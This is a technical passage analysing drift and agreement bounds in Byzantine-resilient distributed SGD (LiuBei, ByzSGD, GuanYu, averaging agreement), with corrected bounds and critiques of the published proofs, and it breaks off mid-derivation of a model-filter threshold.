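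$$\|\mathrm{MDA}_x-\mathrm{MDA}_z\|\le 3\Delta$$

whatever the Byzantine workers send. The proof needs only the triangle inequality:

1. At least $n-f$ of the gradients at server $x$ are honest, so some group of the right size is entirely honest and has a diameter of at most $\Delta$. MDA picks the smallest diameter, so the diameter of its group is also at most $\Delta$.
2. The group has $n-f$ members, which is more than $f$, so at least one is honest. Every other member lies within $\Delta$ of that honest gradient, and so does the group's average.
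3. In the same way, the output of server $z$ lies within $\Delta$ of some honest gradient.
4. Those two honest gradients are themselves at most $\Delta$ apart. Adding the three distances gives $3\Delta$.

The argument also covers an asynchronous network, where the servers hold gradients from different workers, as long as each server waits for at least $2f+1$ gradients.

A slightly closer count, which neither paper makes, gives a smaller factor. At most $f$ of the $n-f$ gradients in a group are Byzantine, so they can pull its average away from the average of its honest members by at most $\Delta f/(n-f)$. Two such honest averages are at most $\Delta$ apart. The factor is therefore

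$$1+\frac{2f}{n-f}$$

For three workers, this is 2, which the attacker in the example nearly reached. For 20 workers, it is 2.33 with eight attackers and 1.11 with one. It approaches 3 only when there are many workers and almost half are Byzantine.

The lemma limits how much the servers' outputs differ, but both outputs could still be bad. MDA gives a useful direction only if the honest gradients agree well enough, and both papers require the standard deviation of those gradients to be less than $(n-f)/(2f)$ times the length of the true gradient. For 20 workers with eight attackers, that factor is 0.75. In the LiuBei paper, El Mhamdi and colleagues checked the condition over the first 100 steps of training. A mini-batch of 128 images met it for one Byzantine worker, but 256 images were too few for five. When eight of the 20 workers used an attack that shifts every coordinate slightly, accuracy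 fell from 67% to about 40%.

### The published limit on the interval

Both papers use the factor-three lemma to decide how long the servers may work separately. Start two honest servers from the same model. In each step, the distance between them grows by at most the learning rate times the difference between their MDA outputs. After $\tau$ steps,

$$\|\theta_\tau^x-\theta_\tau^z\|\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}3\,\eta_t\,\max_{i,j}\|g_t^i-g_t^j\|$$

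where $i$ and $j$ run over the honest workers. This inequality is correct.

The papers then replace each gradient difference with $l$ times the distance between the models at which the two workers computed their gradients. They suppose that no two honest models are ever more than some distance $K$ apart, and they use the first learning rate $\eta_1$ throughout because their rates only decrease. This gives

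$$\|\theta_\tau^x-\theta_\tau^z\|\;\le\;3\,\eta_1\,l\,K\,\tau$$

To keep the right-hand side at or below $K$, they require

$$T\le\frac{1}{3\,\eta_1\,l}$$

If $\eta_1 l=0.001$, the servers may take at most 333 steps between exchanges. El Mhamdi and colleagues give this maximum for their setup, and the ByzSGD experiments use the same interval. Both papers call the limit a safety bound and warn that a longer interval would break MDA's condition on the noise.

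### The missing noise

The Lipschitz constant limits differences between true gradients, but workers send noisy estimates. In the earlier example, two workers with the same model at $\theta=1$ computed gradients of 6 and 2 from different mini-batches. The distance between their models was zero, so the papers' replacement would give a gradient difference of zero, but the actual difference was 4.

This omission removes the noise that starts the drift between servers. Without noise, honest workers starting from the same model would all send the same gradient, so $\Delta$ would be zero. By the factor-three lemma, the servers' outputs would then be identical, whatever the attacker sent. The same would happen at every later step, so the servers would never separate.

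The algebra leads to the same conclusion. Let $K$ be the largest distance that actually occurs during the interval. The argument gives $K\le 3\eta_1 lT\,K$. If $T$ is below the published limit, then $3\eta_1 lT<1$ and $K$ must be 0, so the derivation, taken literally, proves that there is no drift.

This can go far wrong when the loss has a constant slope. Suppose the true gradient is 1.1 everywhere, so that $l=0$ and the formula permits an unlimited interval. Noise makes the two honest workers send 1.0 and 1.2 at every step, in either order, while the attacker keeps sending 0.81 to one server and 1.39 to the other. With a learning rate of 0.1, the servers move 0.039 farther apart at each step and are 3.9 apart after 100 steps. Random errors usually partly cancel over many steps, but here the attacker can push a given server in the same direction every time.

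The limit also has no real connection to MDA's condition on the noise, which depends on the noise, the length of the true gradient and the numbers of workers and attackers. None of these appear in $1/(3\eta_1 l)$.

### A corrected bound

The correction that follows is new here and appears in neither paper. It keeps the factor-three lemma and puts the noise back. Let $D(t)$ be the expected largest distance between two honest servers after $t$ steps. Write each gradient as the true gradient plus an error, and let $s$ be the expected largest distance between the errors of two honest workers. Suppose for now that every honest worker uses a model from an honest server. Then the expected honest gap is at most $l\,D(t)+s$, and

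$$D(t+1)\;\le\;D(t)+3\eta\,\bigl(l\,D(t)+s\bigr)\;=\;(1+3\eta l)\,D(t)+3\eta s$$

The last term creates new drift at every step, and the factor $1+3\eta l$ amplifies the drift that is already there. To solve the recursion, add $s/l$ to both sides:

$$D(t+1)+\frac{s}{l}\;\le\;(1+3\eta l)\left(D(t)+\frac{s}{l}\right)$$

The quantity $D+s/l$ thus grows by at most the same factor each time. Starting from identical models, $D(0)=0$, so

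$$D(T)\;\le\;\frac{s}{l}\left((1+3\eta l)^T-1\right)\;\le\;\frac{s}{l}\left(e^{3\eta lT}-1\right)$$

At the published limit, $T=1/(3\eta l)$, the exponent is 1 and the bound becomes $(e-1)\,s/l$, or about $1.72\,s/l$. With $\eta=0.001$, $l=1$ and $s=0.5$, the servers may be up to about 0.86 apart when they exchange models. The table gives the bound for other intervals.

| Steps between exchanges | Bound on the expected drift |
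|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 333 | 0.86 |
| 666 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 |

The bound grows almost in proportion to $T$ at first and exponentially later. The exponential growth begins to matter at roughly $T = 1/(3\eta l)$, which is 333 steps here, though nothing changes abruptly at that point. El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that $T$ steps multiply the distance by $T$ in the worst case. Under the corrected bound, the factor is about 570 for 333 steps and over 6,000 for 1,000 steps.

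It makes more sense to choose the largest acceptable drift $D_{\max}$ and work out the interval from that:

$$T\;\le\;\frac{1}{3\eta l}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{l\,D_{\max}}{s}\right)$$

To keep drift at or below 0.1 in the example, the servers should exchange models every 60 steps. Less noise allows a longer interval. The published formula gives 333 steps in either case.

Several details affect how to use the bound:

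- **The number of attackers.** The smaller factor $1+2f/(n-f)$ can replace the 3. For 20 workers and an interval of 333 steps, it lowers the bound from 0.86 to 0.59 with eight attackers and to 0.22 with one.
- **The learning-rate schedule.** As in the bound for delays, the sum of the rates replaces $\eta T$ when the rate varies. The published formula uses the first rate, which is safe only if later rates are no higher. If warm-up starts at 0.00001, the formula allows 33,333 steps for $l=1$, although at a later rate of 0.01 it would allow only 33.
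- **The starting gap.** After the first interval, the servers may not start from identical models. Any gap left by the exchange also grows, by a factor of about 2.7 over 333 steps. A leftover gap of 0.1 raises the bound from 0.86 to about 1.13.
- **Poisoned models.** A LiuBei worker may accept a poisoned model that passes the distance filter. Its gradient can then differ from the others by more than $l\,D(t)+s$, and the drift between servers can exceed the bound.

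Like the earlier bound with noise, this one limits only an average, so a filter needs a margin above it.

### The noise term in ByzSGD's other proof

The ByzSGD paper already contains a recursion with noise, in its proof for asynchronous networks. There, El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the spread of the servers differently. For each parameter they take the difference between the highest and lowest honest value, and they add these differences up. If $\Delta_\theta$ is this sum, $h$ the number of honest workers, $\sigma'$ a limit on the expected error of one gradient and $d$ the number of parameters, one step changes the expected spread to at most

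$$(1+3d\eta l)\,\Delta_\theta+6d\eta h\sigma'$$

This has the same form as the corrected recursion, with $2h\sigma'$ in place of $s$ and an extra factor of $d$. The proof for synchronous networks in the same paper omits the noise term.

The asynchronous version is much too loose to serve as a threshold. It includes the factor $d$ because the proof bounds the change in each parameter by the change in the whole vector. For the default network in the experiments, which has 1.76 million parameters, the bound on the spread grows more than 5,000-fold in one step when $\eta l=0.001$. This doesn't affect the proof, which concerns the distant future, when the learning rate has shrunk towards zero, but a filter has to work at the current rate.

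The noise estimate is also loose, because the proof bounds the largest of $h$ errors by adding them all up. This gives $24\sigma'$ for twelve honest workers. In a space with many dimensions, two independent errors are often nearly perpendicular, so the distance between them is only about 1.4 times their length. An $s$ of 0.5 would then correspond to a typical error of 0.35. A better approach is to measure $s$ directly by comparing gradients that trusted workers compute from the same model.

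### What the experiments say about the interval

El Mhamdi and colleagues varied $T$ in a run without Byzantine machines. Accuracy after a given number of updates hardly changed, and a larger $T$ made training faster because the servers communicated less. This experiment cannot test the drift bound, since synchronous servers with only honest workers don't drift.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Byzantine machine that reversed the direction of the correct vector. Exchanging models at every step was slowest but gave the most stable training. Longer intervals caused more noise and oscillation near the end, although training converged for every interval tested, up to 333. This is consistent with drift that grows gradually with $T$. But the derivation covers an attacker that separates the servers by sending them different, slightly wrong vectors, and this experiment did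 not test that attack. The longest interval tested was also the supposed limit, so the experiment does not show whether training fails beyond it.

Both papers note that the relation between the interval and the spread of the servers depends on the data and the model. They suggest that more frequent exchanges may speed up convergence in some cases, even when the interval is already below the limit.

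### Many local steps on different data

So far, the honest workers have drawn their mini-batches from the same kind of data. In federated learning, each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, trains on its own data and sends only the resulting model or update. Participants take many steps between exchanges, and their models drift apart even if they are all honest.

Suppose one participant's data averages $-0.5$ and another's averages $+0.5$, with the loss $2(\theta-x)^2$ from before. Both start at $\theta=1$ with a learning rate of 0.1 and use all their data at every step, so there is no mini-batch noise. After one step they are at 0.4 and 0.8. The gap grows from 0.4 to 0.64, then 0.784, and approaches 1 as each model settles at its own minimum. A difference in data keeps pushing the models apart in the same direction, unlike mini-batch noise, which changes direction from one step to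 the next.

Data and Diggavi, in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, bound this drift. They assume that at any model, the true gradient on one participant's data differs from the average over all participants by at most $\zeta$. In the example $\zeta$ is 2. A reliable server gives everyone the same model at the start of a round, and each participant takes $T$ steps. For any two honest participants $r$ and $q$, the squared distances over the round add up to

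$$\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{round}}\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_t^r-\theta_t^q\|^2\;\le\;7\,T^3\eta^2\left(\sigma^2+3\zeta^2\right)\qquad\text{if }\;\eta\le\frac{1}{8Tl}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the limit on the expected squared error of a mini-batch gradient. Dividing by $T$ and taking the root gives a typical distance of at most $2.65\,\eta T\sqrt{\sigma^2+3\zeta^2}$.

The condition on the learning rate limits the interval to $T\le 1/(8\eta l)$, or 125 steps for $\eta l=0.001$. This limit has the same form as the LiuBei limit, but the bound here still includes the noise. With $\eta=0.001$, $l=1$, $\sigma=0.35$ and 125 steps, the typical distance is at most 0.12 if all replicas have the same kind of data, and at most 0.58 if $\zeta=1$.

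The noise part of the bound is very loose. On a loss with a constant slope, independent errors of this size would separate two participants by only about 0.0055 by the end of the round. The distance grows with $\sqrt{T}$ because their errors partly cancel and no attacker chooses among their gradients at each step. Differences in their data can push them apart by up to $2\zeta\eta T=0.25$ in the same round, which is much closer to the bound.

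The corrected recursion for servers also works here. Each participant applies its own gradient without MDA, so the factor of 3 disappears, and the difference in data adds up to $2\zeta$ to the noise gap:

$$D(T)\;\le\;\frac{2\zeta+s}{l}\left(e^{\eta lT}-1\right)$$

With $\zeta=1$ and $s=0.5$, this bound is 0.33 after 125 steps. Unlike the bound of Data and Diggavi, it does not require a small learning rate, so it also applies after 333 steps, when the distance is at most 0.99.

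Clipping gradients to length $G$ gives an even simpler bound. As before, each participant moves at most $\eta TG$, so two that start together end at most $2\eta TG$ apart. For $G=2$ and 125 steps, that is 0.5. Data and Diggavi object to assuming a limit on gradient length, because it hides the effect of differing data on convergence. This matters less for a filter, since the limit holds for every honest model whatever its data, but the bound is looser than necessary when the data are similar.

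Data and Diggavi tested their method on handwritten digits with 200 participants, 25 of them corrupt. Each participant had 800 images of one digit and 100 each of two others, and took seven steps per round. The server used a robust estimate of the mean that repeatedly gives less weight to updates that stand out. The method did about as well as training without attackers against four of six attacks, but its accuracy was about 0.1 lower against the other two.

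These results support the aggregation method more than the drift bound. The learning rate started at 0.08, so with seven steps the bound's condition holds only if $l$ is at most 0.22. Data and Diggavi also aggregate updates from many participants at once, so the server can compare them. A machine that receives only one model can't tell whether that model is far away because of unusual data or poisoning.

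### Local steps in large-model training

Low-communication training of large language models uses the same pattern. In the Covenant run, all peers start each round from the same model, so the distance between the changes two peers upload equals the distance between their models at the end of the round. The validator can therefore measure drift without knowing $l$, the noise or the differences in data. Compression makes this measurement approximate, and the estimate has to exclude uploads from hostile peers.

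Drift is harder to compute in advance for large language models, because developers usually train them with Adam or a similar optimizer instead of plain SGD. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. At the first step, it moves a parameter by about the learning rate $\eta$ whether the gradient is 0.001 or 1,000. Two peers with gradients of 0.001 and $-0.001$ therefore move the parameter by about $\eta$ in opposite directions, although their gradients barely differ. The Lipschitz constant limits the difference between the gradients but not between these steps, so neither the bound of Data and Diggavi nor the corrected recursion applies directly. A limit on step length still bounds the drift. If no step is longer than $u$, two honest peers that start together are at most $2Tu$ apart after $T$ steps, or $60u$ after a 30-step round.

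## Bringing replicas back together with a median

Every $T$ steps, ByzSGD's servers stop working separately and combine their models in what El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the gather phase. Each server sends its model to all the others, waits until it holds $q$ models including its own, and replaces its model with their coordinate-wise median. For each parameter, the server sorts the $q$ values and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if $q$ is even. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) had already proposed median-based rules for combining gradients at one server. ByzSGD applies the median to models. Its workers also take the coordinate-wise median of the models they receive before computing a gradient.

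In this section, $n$ and $f$ count servers. As with gradients, a server can wait for at most $n-f$ models. ByzSGD also requires the number it waits for, $q$, to be at least $2f+2$, so that honest models outnumber Byzantine ones by at least two. Together, these limits require at least $3f+2$ servers.

### One parameter at five servers

With one Byzantine server, the smallest system has five servers, and each waits for four models, including its own. Suppose that for one parameter the honest servers A, B, C and D hold 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. Each receives two honest values and one from the attacker, who can send a different value to each server.

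| Server | Own value | Honest values received | Attacker's value | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 and 1.5 | $-100$ | 1.1 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.0 and 1.5 | $-100$ | 1.1 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.2 and 2.0 | 100 | 1.75 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.2 and 1.5 | 100 | 1.75 |

The gap between the highest and lowest honest value shrinks from 1.0 to 0.65.

The gap can never grow. More than half of the values at each server are honest, so the median lies between the lowest and highest honest values, whatever the attacker sends and whichever messages arrive first.

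But the gap doesn't always shrink. Suppose A and B hold 0 while C and D hold 1. A receives 0 from B, 1 from C or D, and $-100$, so its median is 0. C receives 1 from D, 0 from A or B, and 100, so its median is 1. If B and D receive similar messages, all four honest servers keep their original values.

### Why the proof adds up the parameters separately

It would be natural to track the largest Euclidean distance between two honest servers. The median can increase that distance, even though it never increases the gap in any single parameter. Take three parameters and four honest models:

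$$(0,0,0),\quad (0,1,1),\quad (1,0,1),\quad (1,1,0)$$

Any two honest models are $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ apart. The first server takes the median of its own model, the second and third models, and $(-9,-9,-9)$ from the attacker, and gets $(0,0,0.5)$. The fourth server takes the median of its own model, the same second and third models, and $(9,9,9)$ from the attacker, and gets $(1,1,1)$. The two servers' models are now 1.5 apart.

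El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore track $\Delta$, the spread from the last section, which is the sum of the gaps in all $d$ parameters. In the example, $\Delta$ is 3, and the median cannot raise it.

$\Delta$ is always at least as large as the Euclidean distance between any two honest servers, so a bound on $\Delta$ also bounds that distance, but loosely when the model has many parameters. If two copies of ByzSGD's default network, which has 1.76 million parameters, are 0.1 apart and differ equally in every parameter, $\Delta$ is about 133. The paper's worst-case bound on $\Delta$ is $d^{3/2}$ times the largest distance between honest servers, or 2.3 billion times for this network. A tighter calculation lowers this factor to $\sqrt{(n-f-1)\,d}$, or about 2,300 with four honest servers.

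The same count also gives a limit that does not depend on $d$, although the paper does not state it. For each parameter, the squared gap is at most twice the sum of the squared deviations from the honest average. Summed over all parameters, this means that honest servers at most $D$ apart before the exchange are at most $\sqrt{n-f-1}\;D$ apart after it. With four honest servers, the factor is 1.73, so a drift of 0.1 can grow to at most 0.17, however many parameters the model has. This limit holds for every exchange, but it doesn't guarantee that the servers get closer.

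### Contraction on average

To show that the servers do get closer, El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that message delays are random. A delivery pattern specifies which honest models reach each honest server in time. They assume that every possible pattern has a probability of at least $\rho > 0$, and they look for one pattern that shrinks the gap in a given parameter:

1. Divide the honest servers at the midpoint between the lowest and highest value. One side has at least half of them. Suppose it is the upper side.
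2. Consider a pattern in which every server receives values from the upper side only. At most one honest value at each server, its own, is then below the midpoint.
3. The median is at least the average of the two smallest honest values at that server. One of them is at least the lowest value overall, and the other is at least the midpoint. Every median therefore lies at least a quarter of the way up, and the new gap is at most three quarters of the old one.
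4. Under any other pattern, the gap at worst stays the same.

The expected gap is therefore at most $1-\rho/4$ times the old one. Different parameters may need different patterns, but expectations add up, so the same factor applies to the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{after}}]\le m\,\Delta_{\text{before}},\qquad m=1-\frac{\rho}{4}$$

The proof needs enough servers on one side to supply all the servers, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume $q\le(n-f)/2$. Since they also require $q\ge 2f+2$, $n$ must be at least $5f+4$. Tolerating one Byzantine server therefore takes nine servers, although they claim that five are enough. Their algorithm also waits for $n-f$ models, which always violates the assumption that $q\le(n-f)/2$.

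It is enough for at least half of a server's $q$ values, including its own, to come from the larger side, so the stricter requirement that they all come from one side is unnecessary. For even $q$, the higher of the two middle values is then at least the midpoint, and the lower one is no lower than the lowest honest value. For odd $q$, the median is at least the midpoint. The larger side has at least half of the $n-f$ honest servers, and $q$ is at most $n-f$, so a suitable pattern always exists. This argument, which is not in the paper, restores the paper's $3f+2$ and works even if all the Byzantine messages arrive in time.

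The guaranteed contraction is very slow. In the five-server system, each honest server receives either two or all three of the other honest values, so there are four possibilities per server and $4^4=256$ patterns. The rarest pattern has a probability of at most 1/256, so $m$ is at least 0.999, and the proof guarantees that the expected spread has halved only after about 710 exchanges. With eight servers, two of them Byzantine, there are about 17 million patterns, and guaranteeing the same halving takes at least 47 million exchanges.

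Contraction can be much faster than the proof guarantees, because many patterns shrink the gap and the proof counts only one. For example, with two 0s and two 1s and all 256 patterns equally likely, the expected gap is at most 0.86, even if an attacker sees the pattern before picking the worst values.

### Putting drift and contraction together

In ByzSGD's asynchronous version, the attacker can interfere when servers send models to workers, when workers send gradients to servers and when servers exchange models. The workers' medians limit the first attack, since the honest workers' models spread no more than the servers' models do. MDA limits the second, and the servers' own median limits the third. If the servers exchange models after every step, the spread satisfies

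$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{t+1}]\le(m+A\eta_t)\,\Delta_t+B\eta_t,\qquad A=3dl,\quad B=6dh\sigma'$$

where, as before, $h$ is the number of honest workers and $\sigma'$ limits the expected error of one gradient.

With a constant learning rate, the outcome depends on whether $m+A\eta$ is below 1. If it is, the bound approaches a floor, at which each step adds as much drift as the median removes:

$$\Delta_\infty=\frac{B\eta}{1-m-A\eta}$$

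The table uses the made-up values $m=0.9$, $A=2$ and $B=5$.

| Learning rate $\eta$ | $m+A\eta$ | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | none |

The floor is roughly proportional to the learning rate when the rate is low. It rises steeply as the rate approaches $\eta=(1-m)/A$, which is 0.05 here, and at or above that rate the bound grows without limit.

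A decaying learning rate eventually makes $m+A\eta_t$ smaller than 1. Old drift then fades exponentially, and the spread becomes roughly proportional to the current learning rate, at about $B\eta_t/(1-m)$. With $\eta_t=1/t$ and the same constants, the bound first climbs to about 125 near step 20 because the early rates are too high, then falls to about 0.05 at step 1,000 and 0.005 at step 10,000. So the servers' models converge to each other, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude.

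Their final formula has a mistake. It gives the floor as $24dl\eta/\rho$, which would be zero for a loss with a constant slope ($l=0$), no matter how noisy the gradients are. The proof rescales $\Delta$ by $l/(2h\sigma')$ to simplify the algebra and never scales it back. Scaling it back gives a floor of $48dh\sigma'\eta/\rho$.

With realistic constants, the bound is of no use for an actual training run. For 1.76 million parameters, $l=1$ and the five-server value of $m$, a floor exists only if the learning rate is below about $2\times10^{-10}$. A rate of $1/t$ reaches that limit after 5.4 billion steps. At half the limit, the floor is $B/A=2h\sigma'/l$, or 8.4 for twelve honest workers and $\sigma'=0.35$. A server with such a low learning rate has practically stopped training, so a threshold of 8.4 would be far too high.

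### The steps between exchanges

The recursion includes a median at every step, but ByzSGD applies one only every $T$ steps. In between, the spread can grow by a factor of $1+A\eta$ per step with nothing to counteract it. Over a whole cycle of $T$ steps and one exchange,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{next}}]\le m\left[(1+A\eta)^T\Delta+\frac{B}{A}\left((1+A\eta)^T-1\right)\right]$$

The servers get closer only if $m(1+A\eta)^T$ is below 1. With the made-up constants and $\eta=0.01$, they can take at most five steps between exchanges. The floor is 37 with five steps, compared with about 0.6 when they exchange at every step. With six steps, the bound grows without limit.

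The paper's interval, $T=1/(3\eta l)$, is much too long by this standard. Because $A$ contains the number of parameters $d$, the bound allows the spread to grow by a factor of almost $e^d$ over that interval when the learning rate is low, which is more than any median can offset.

If $T$ stays fixed while the learning rate falls towards zero, however, $(1+A\eta)^T$ approaches 1, and the median eventually wins.

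### Does every delivery pattern really occur?

The contraction depends on favourable message delays, which may never occur in a real network. Suppose A and B are in one data centre, C and D are in another, and the Byzantine server has a fast connection to both. A always receives B's model and the attacker's before the second model from the other data centre, so it has two 0s, one 1 and whatever the attacker sends. This is the deadlock from the earlier example, and it can last for the whole run.

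An adversary who can delay messages could create the same deadlock in any network. ByzSGD's threat model rules this out because the adversary controls only the Byzantine machines. The paper also assumes that no pattern of network partitioning between honest servers lasts forever.

The problem is worse in a synchronous network because every server waits for all $n$ models, so there is only one delivery pattern and the outcome does not depend on chance. The attacker sends $-9$ to A and B and 9 to C and D. A and B then have the values $-9, 0, 0, 1, 1$, with a median of 0, while C and D have $0, 0, 1, 1, 9$, with a median of 1, so the exchange leaves the servers as far apart as before. More honest servers would not help if half of them held each value and the total number of servers was odd.

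The attacker can also create this split. In the last section's constant-slope example, a Byzantine worker drove two servers 3.9 apart in 100 steps. It could do the same to two pairs of servers. A median after 100 steps would leave the gap of 3.9 unchanged, and after 200 steps the gap would be 7.8. On a bowl-shaped loss, the gradients would pull the pairs somewhat closer together, but the median would not help.

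Anyone who relies on median contraction should therefore simulate an attacker that tries to keep the honest servers apart, and measure the distance between those servers before and after each exchange. The published experiments with several Byzantine servers did not test this. El-Mhamdi and colleagues declared up to three of their ten servers Byzantine, but none of the ten attacked, and with three declared, the $3f+2$ condition requires eleven servers.

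### The floor under the gradient

Convergence also requires that the servers move towards lower loss, and here the paper makes an assumption that contradicts its theorem. For every honest server and every step, it assumes

$$\|\nabla L(\theta)\|\ge 9h\sigma'+\frac{C\,d\,l^2}{\rho}$$

for some constant $C$. The theorem then concludes that $\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$ goes to zero. Both cannot be true.

The proof makes this assumption because taking the median also moves the servers. A server's total movement in a step is its gradient update plus a jump to the median, and the jump can be as large as the spread. The spread and the gradient update both shrink in proportion to the learning rate, so lowering the rate never makes the jump negligible compared with the update. The proof can guarantee that the total movement reduces the loss only while the true gradient is large enough to outweigh the jump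 and the noise.

The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that training makes progress until the gradient has shrunk to about this size. Even this guarantees little, because with twelve honest workers and $\sigma'=0.35$, the first term alone is 37.8, while no gradient in the earlier running example was longer than 2. The second term contains $d/\rho$, which is at least 450 million for the default network and five servers.

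In the abstract of the paper's 2022 journal version, El-Mhamdi and colleagues still require more than $3f+1$ servers but now call the result "asymptotically optimal" instead of optimal. They don't mention the delivery patterns or the gradient floor there, so anyone who wants to rely on the theorem would need to check how the full proof handles both.

### Contracting at every step: GuanYu

The recursion probably doesn't match the algorithm because it dates from an earlier version of the paper. El-Mhamdi and colleagues posted the first version in May 2019, and it described a system called GuanYu, whose servers exchange models and take the median at every step. The recursion fits that schedule exactly, but not the longer interval introduced with ByzSGD in the revised version of June 2020.

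GuanYu's servers exchange models at every step, which adds little traffic. With five servers and 20 workers, one asynchronous step sends 100 models to workers and 100 gradients back. The exchange among servers adds 20 models, or 10%. The extra round of waiting is a bigger drawback, and ByzSGD avoids it on most steps. Exchanging at every step clearly helps a filter, because honest servers have only one step to drift apart between exchanges. The drift still depends on delivery patterns, so an attacker that can maintain a split between servers can still widen it step by step.

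### Agreement without lucky delays

Most of the same researchers later replaced the median's contraction with a stronger requirement in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020), which drops the central servers. Every machine computes gradients, keeps a model and has its own data, which may differ from the others'. The adversary may delay messages, though not all of them forever. The researchers point out that ByzSGD relies on every communication pattern between honest servers eventually occurring, an assumption they do not make.

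Instead they define a task called averaging agreement. The honest machines start with vectors that are at most $D$ apart and whose average is $\bar x$. They exchange messages for several rounds and end with vectors whose average is $\bar y$. For any chosen number $N$, an algorithm solves the task if it guarantees that

- the final vectors are at most $D/2^N$ apart, and
- the average has moved by at most $CD$, where $C$ is a constant of the algorithm.

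For randomized algorithms, the squares of these limits apply to expected squared distances. Without the second condition, the machines could all end up with the same bad model.

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* gives two algorithms for this task. One uses MDA and needs $n\ge6f+1$ machines. The other needs only $n\ge3f+1$. It uses the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values in each coordinate and averages the rest, and reliable broadcast, a protocol that prevents a Byzantine machine from getting honest machines to accept different versions of the same message.

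The split of two 0s and two 1s shows why averaging helps. Suppose each server in the synchronous example discards its highest and lowest values and averages the rest, instead of taking the median. A and B average 0, 0 and 1 to get 1/3, while C and D average 0, 1 and 1 to get 2/3. The gap falls from 1 to 1/3 in one exchange, even though the attacker sends $-9$ to one pair and 9 to the other. Reliable broadcast would rule out that attack.

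In each training step, the machines run averaging agreement on their gradients, update their models and then run it on the models. A drift bound follows almost directly from the definition. Suppose each agreement halves the distances once. Let $K$ be the largest difference between two honest machines' true gradients at the same model, and let $s$ be the noise gap from the last section. If the models are at most $D_t$ apart, the honest gradients are at most $lD_t+K+s$ apart in expectation, and

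$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}]\le\frac12\left[\left(1+\frac{\eta l}{2}\right)D_t+\frac{\eta(K+s)}{2}\right]$$

With a constant learning rate, the bound settles at $\eta(K+s)/(2-\eta l)$, which is 0.00125 for $\eta=0.001$, $l=1$, $K=2$ and $s=0.5$. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the probability of a lucky pattern, so a filter could use it in practice.

The convergence guarantee is also more modest than ByzSGD's and avoids its contradiction. It bounds the final gradient of the average loss at slightly more than $CK$, not zero, because Byzantine machines can always exploit differences between honest machines' data. No asynchronous algorithm can achieve a $C$ below $2f/(n-f)$. With 13 machines, two of them Byzantine, this limit is 0.36, so for $K=2$ no asynchronous algorithm can guarantee a final gradient below about 0.73. The machines increase their mini-batch sizes as the true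 gradient shrinks during training, to keep noise from adding to the final gradient.

Agreement requires more communication than a single median. In experiments with three ResNet image classifiers, the MDA version slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 compared with an unprotected method when all machines had similar data. The slowdown was almost three times as large when their data differed. The version with reliable broadcast was more than ten times slower even with similar data, and differing data doubled that slowdown.

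## Turning the bound into a rule for rejecting models

In LiuBei and the synchronous version of ByzSGD, a worker tests a single server's model by its distance from the worker's own prediction, instead of combining models from several servers. El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced this test as the "models filter" in the LiuBei paper and call it the "Outliers filter" in the ByzSGD paper.

### The procedure

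All machines start from the same random model, and each worker picks a random server to begin with. A normal step then goes as follows:

1. The worker sends every server the gradient $g_t$ that it computed at its current model $\theta_t$. Each server combines the gradients it receives with MDA and updates its own model.
2. Meanwhile, the worker applies its own gradient to its own copy, which gives the prediction $\hat\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t g_t$.
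3. The worker pulls the new model from one server. It moves on to the next server at each step, in a fixed rotation.
4. It computes a gradient at the pulled model. A second test, the Lipschitz filter, needs this gradient.
5. It measures the distance between the pulled model and the prediction. If the distance is below the threshold and the second test also passes, the worker adopts the model. Otherwise it tries the next server, and it continues until a model passes both tests.

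At the exchange every $T$ steps, each worker pulls from all the servers and combines what it gets, without using the filters.

With four servers, one of them Byzantine, the rotation brings a worker to the Byzantine server once every four steps. If the filters work perfectly, the worker makes five pulls in four steps. Without rejections, 20 workers and four servers send 20 models and 80 gradients per normal step. That is 100 messages, compared with 220 for GuanYu with five servers.

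When a worker rejects a model, it must download another and also discard the gradient it has already computed at the rejected model. Measuring the distance first would avoid much of this wasted computation, since the distance test needs no gradient, but in both papers the worker computes the gradient first.

### Why the network has to be synchronous

The prediction is useful only if the worker and the server are at the same step. In a synchronous network, every honest server receives the worker's gradient before it updates and finishes the update by a known deadline. In an asynchronous network, an honest server may have updated without that gradient or may still be several steps behind, so its model can be far from the prediction even though nobody has tampered with it.

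The worker could widen the threshold by $\eta G$ for each step that a server is behind, as in the bound for delays. But a Byzantine server could then claim to be far behind to get a wider threshold. Without a deadline, a silent server could also keep the worker waiting.

Synchrony reduces the number of workers that ByzSGD needs from $3f+1$ to $2f+1$, although it still needs $3f+2$ servers. But synchrony doesn't guarantee that an honest server uses a given honest worker's gradient. If a system with 20 workers allows for eight Byzantine ones, MDA averages only 12 gradients, and an honest worker's may be among the eight it leaves out.

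### The threshold, term by term

Let $\tau$ be the number of steps since the last exchange, and let $\eta_0$ and $g_0$ be the learning rate and the worker's own gradient at that exchange. With $n$ and $f$ counting workers, the worker accepts a model $\theta$ if

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta\|\;<\;\eta_0\|g_0\|\left[\frac{(3T+2)(n-f)}{4f}+2(\tau-1)\right]$$

The factor $\eta_0\|g_0\|$ is the distance a model moves in one step with gradient $g_0$, so the bracket counts step lengths.

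In both papers, the printed formula uses the learning rate and the gradient from step $T\cdot(t \bmod T)$. At step 335 with $T=333$, that is step 666, which hasn't happened yet. The formula should presumably use the values from the last exchange, which was at step 333.

The derivation starts from the triangle inequality. An honest server's model can differ from the prediction because the worker and the server started the step from different models, or because they applied different gradients:

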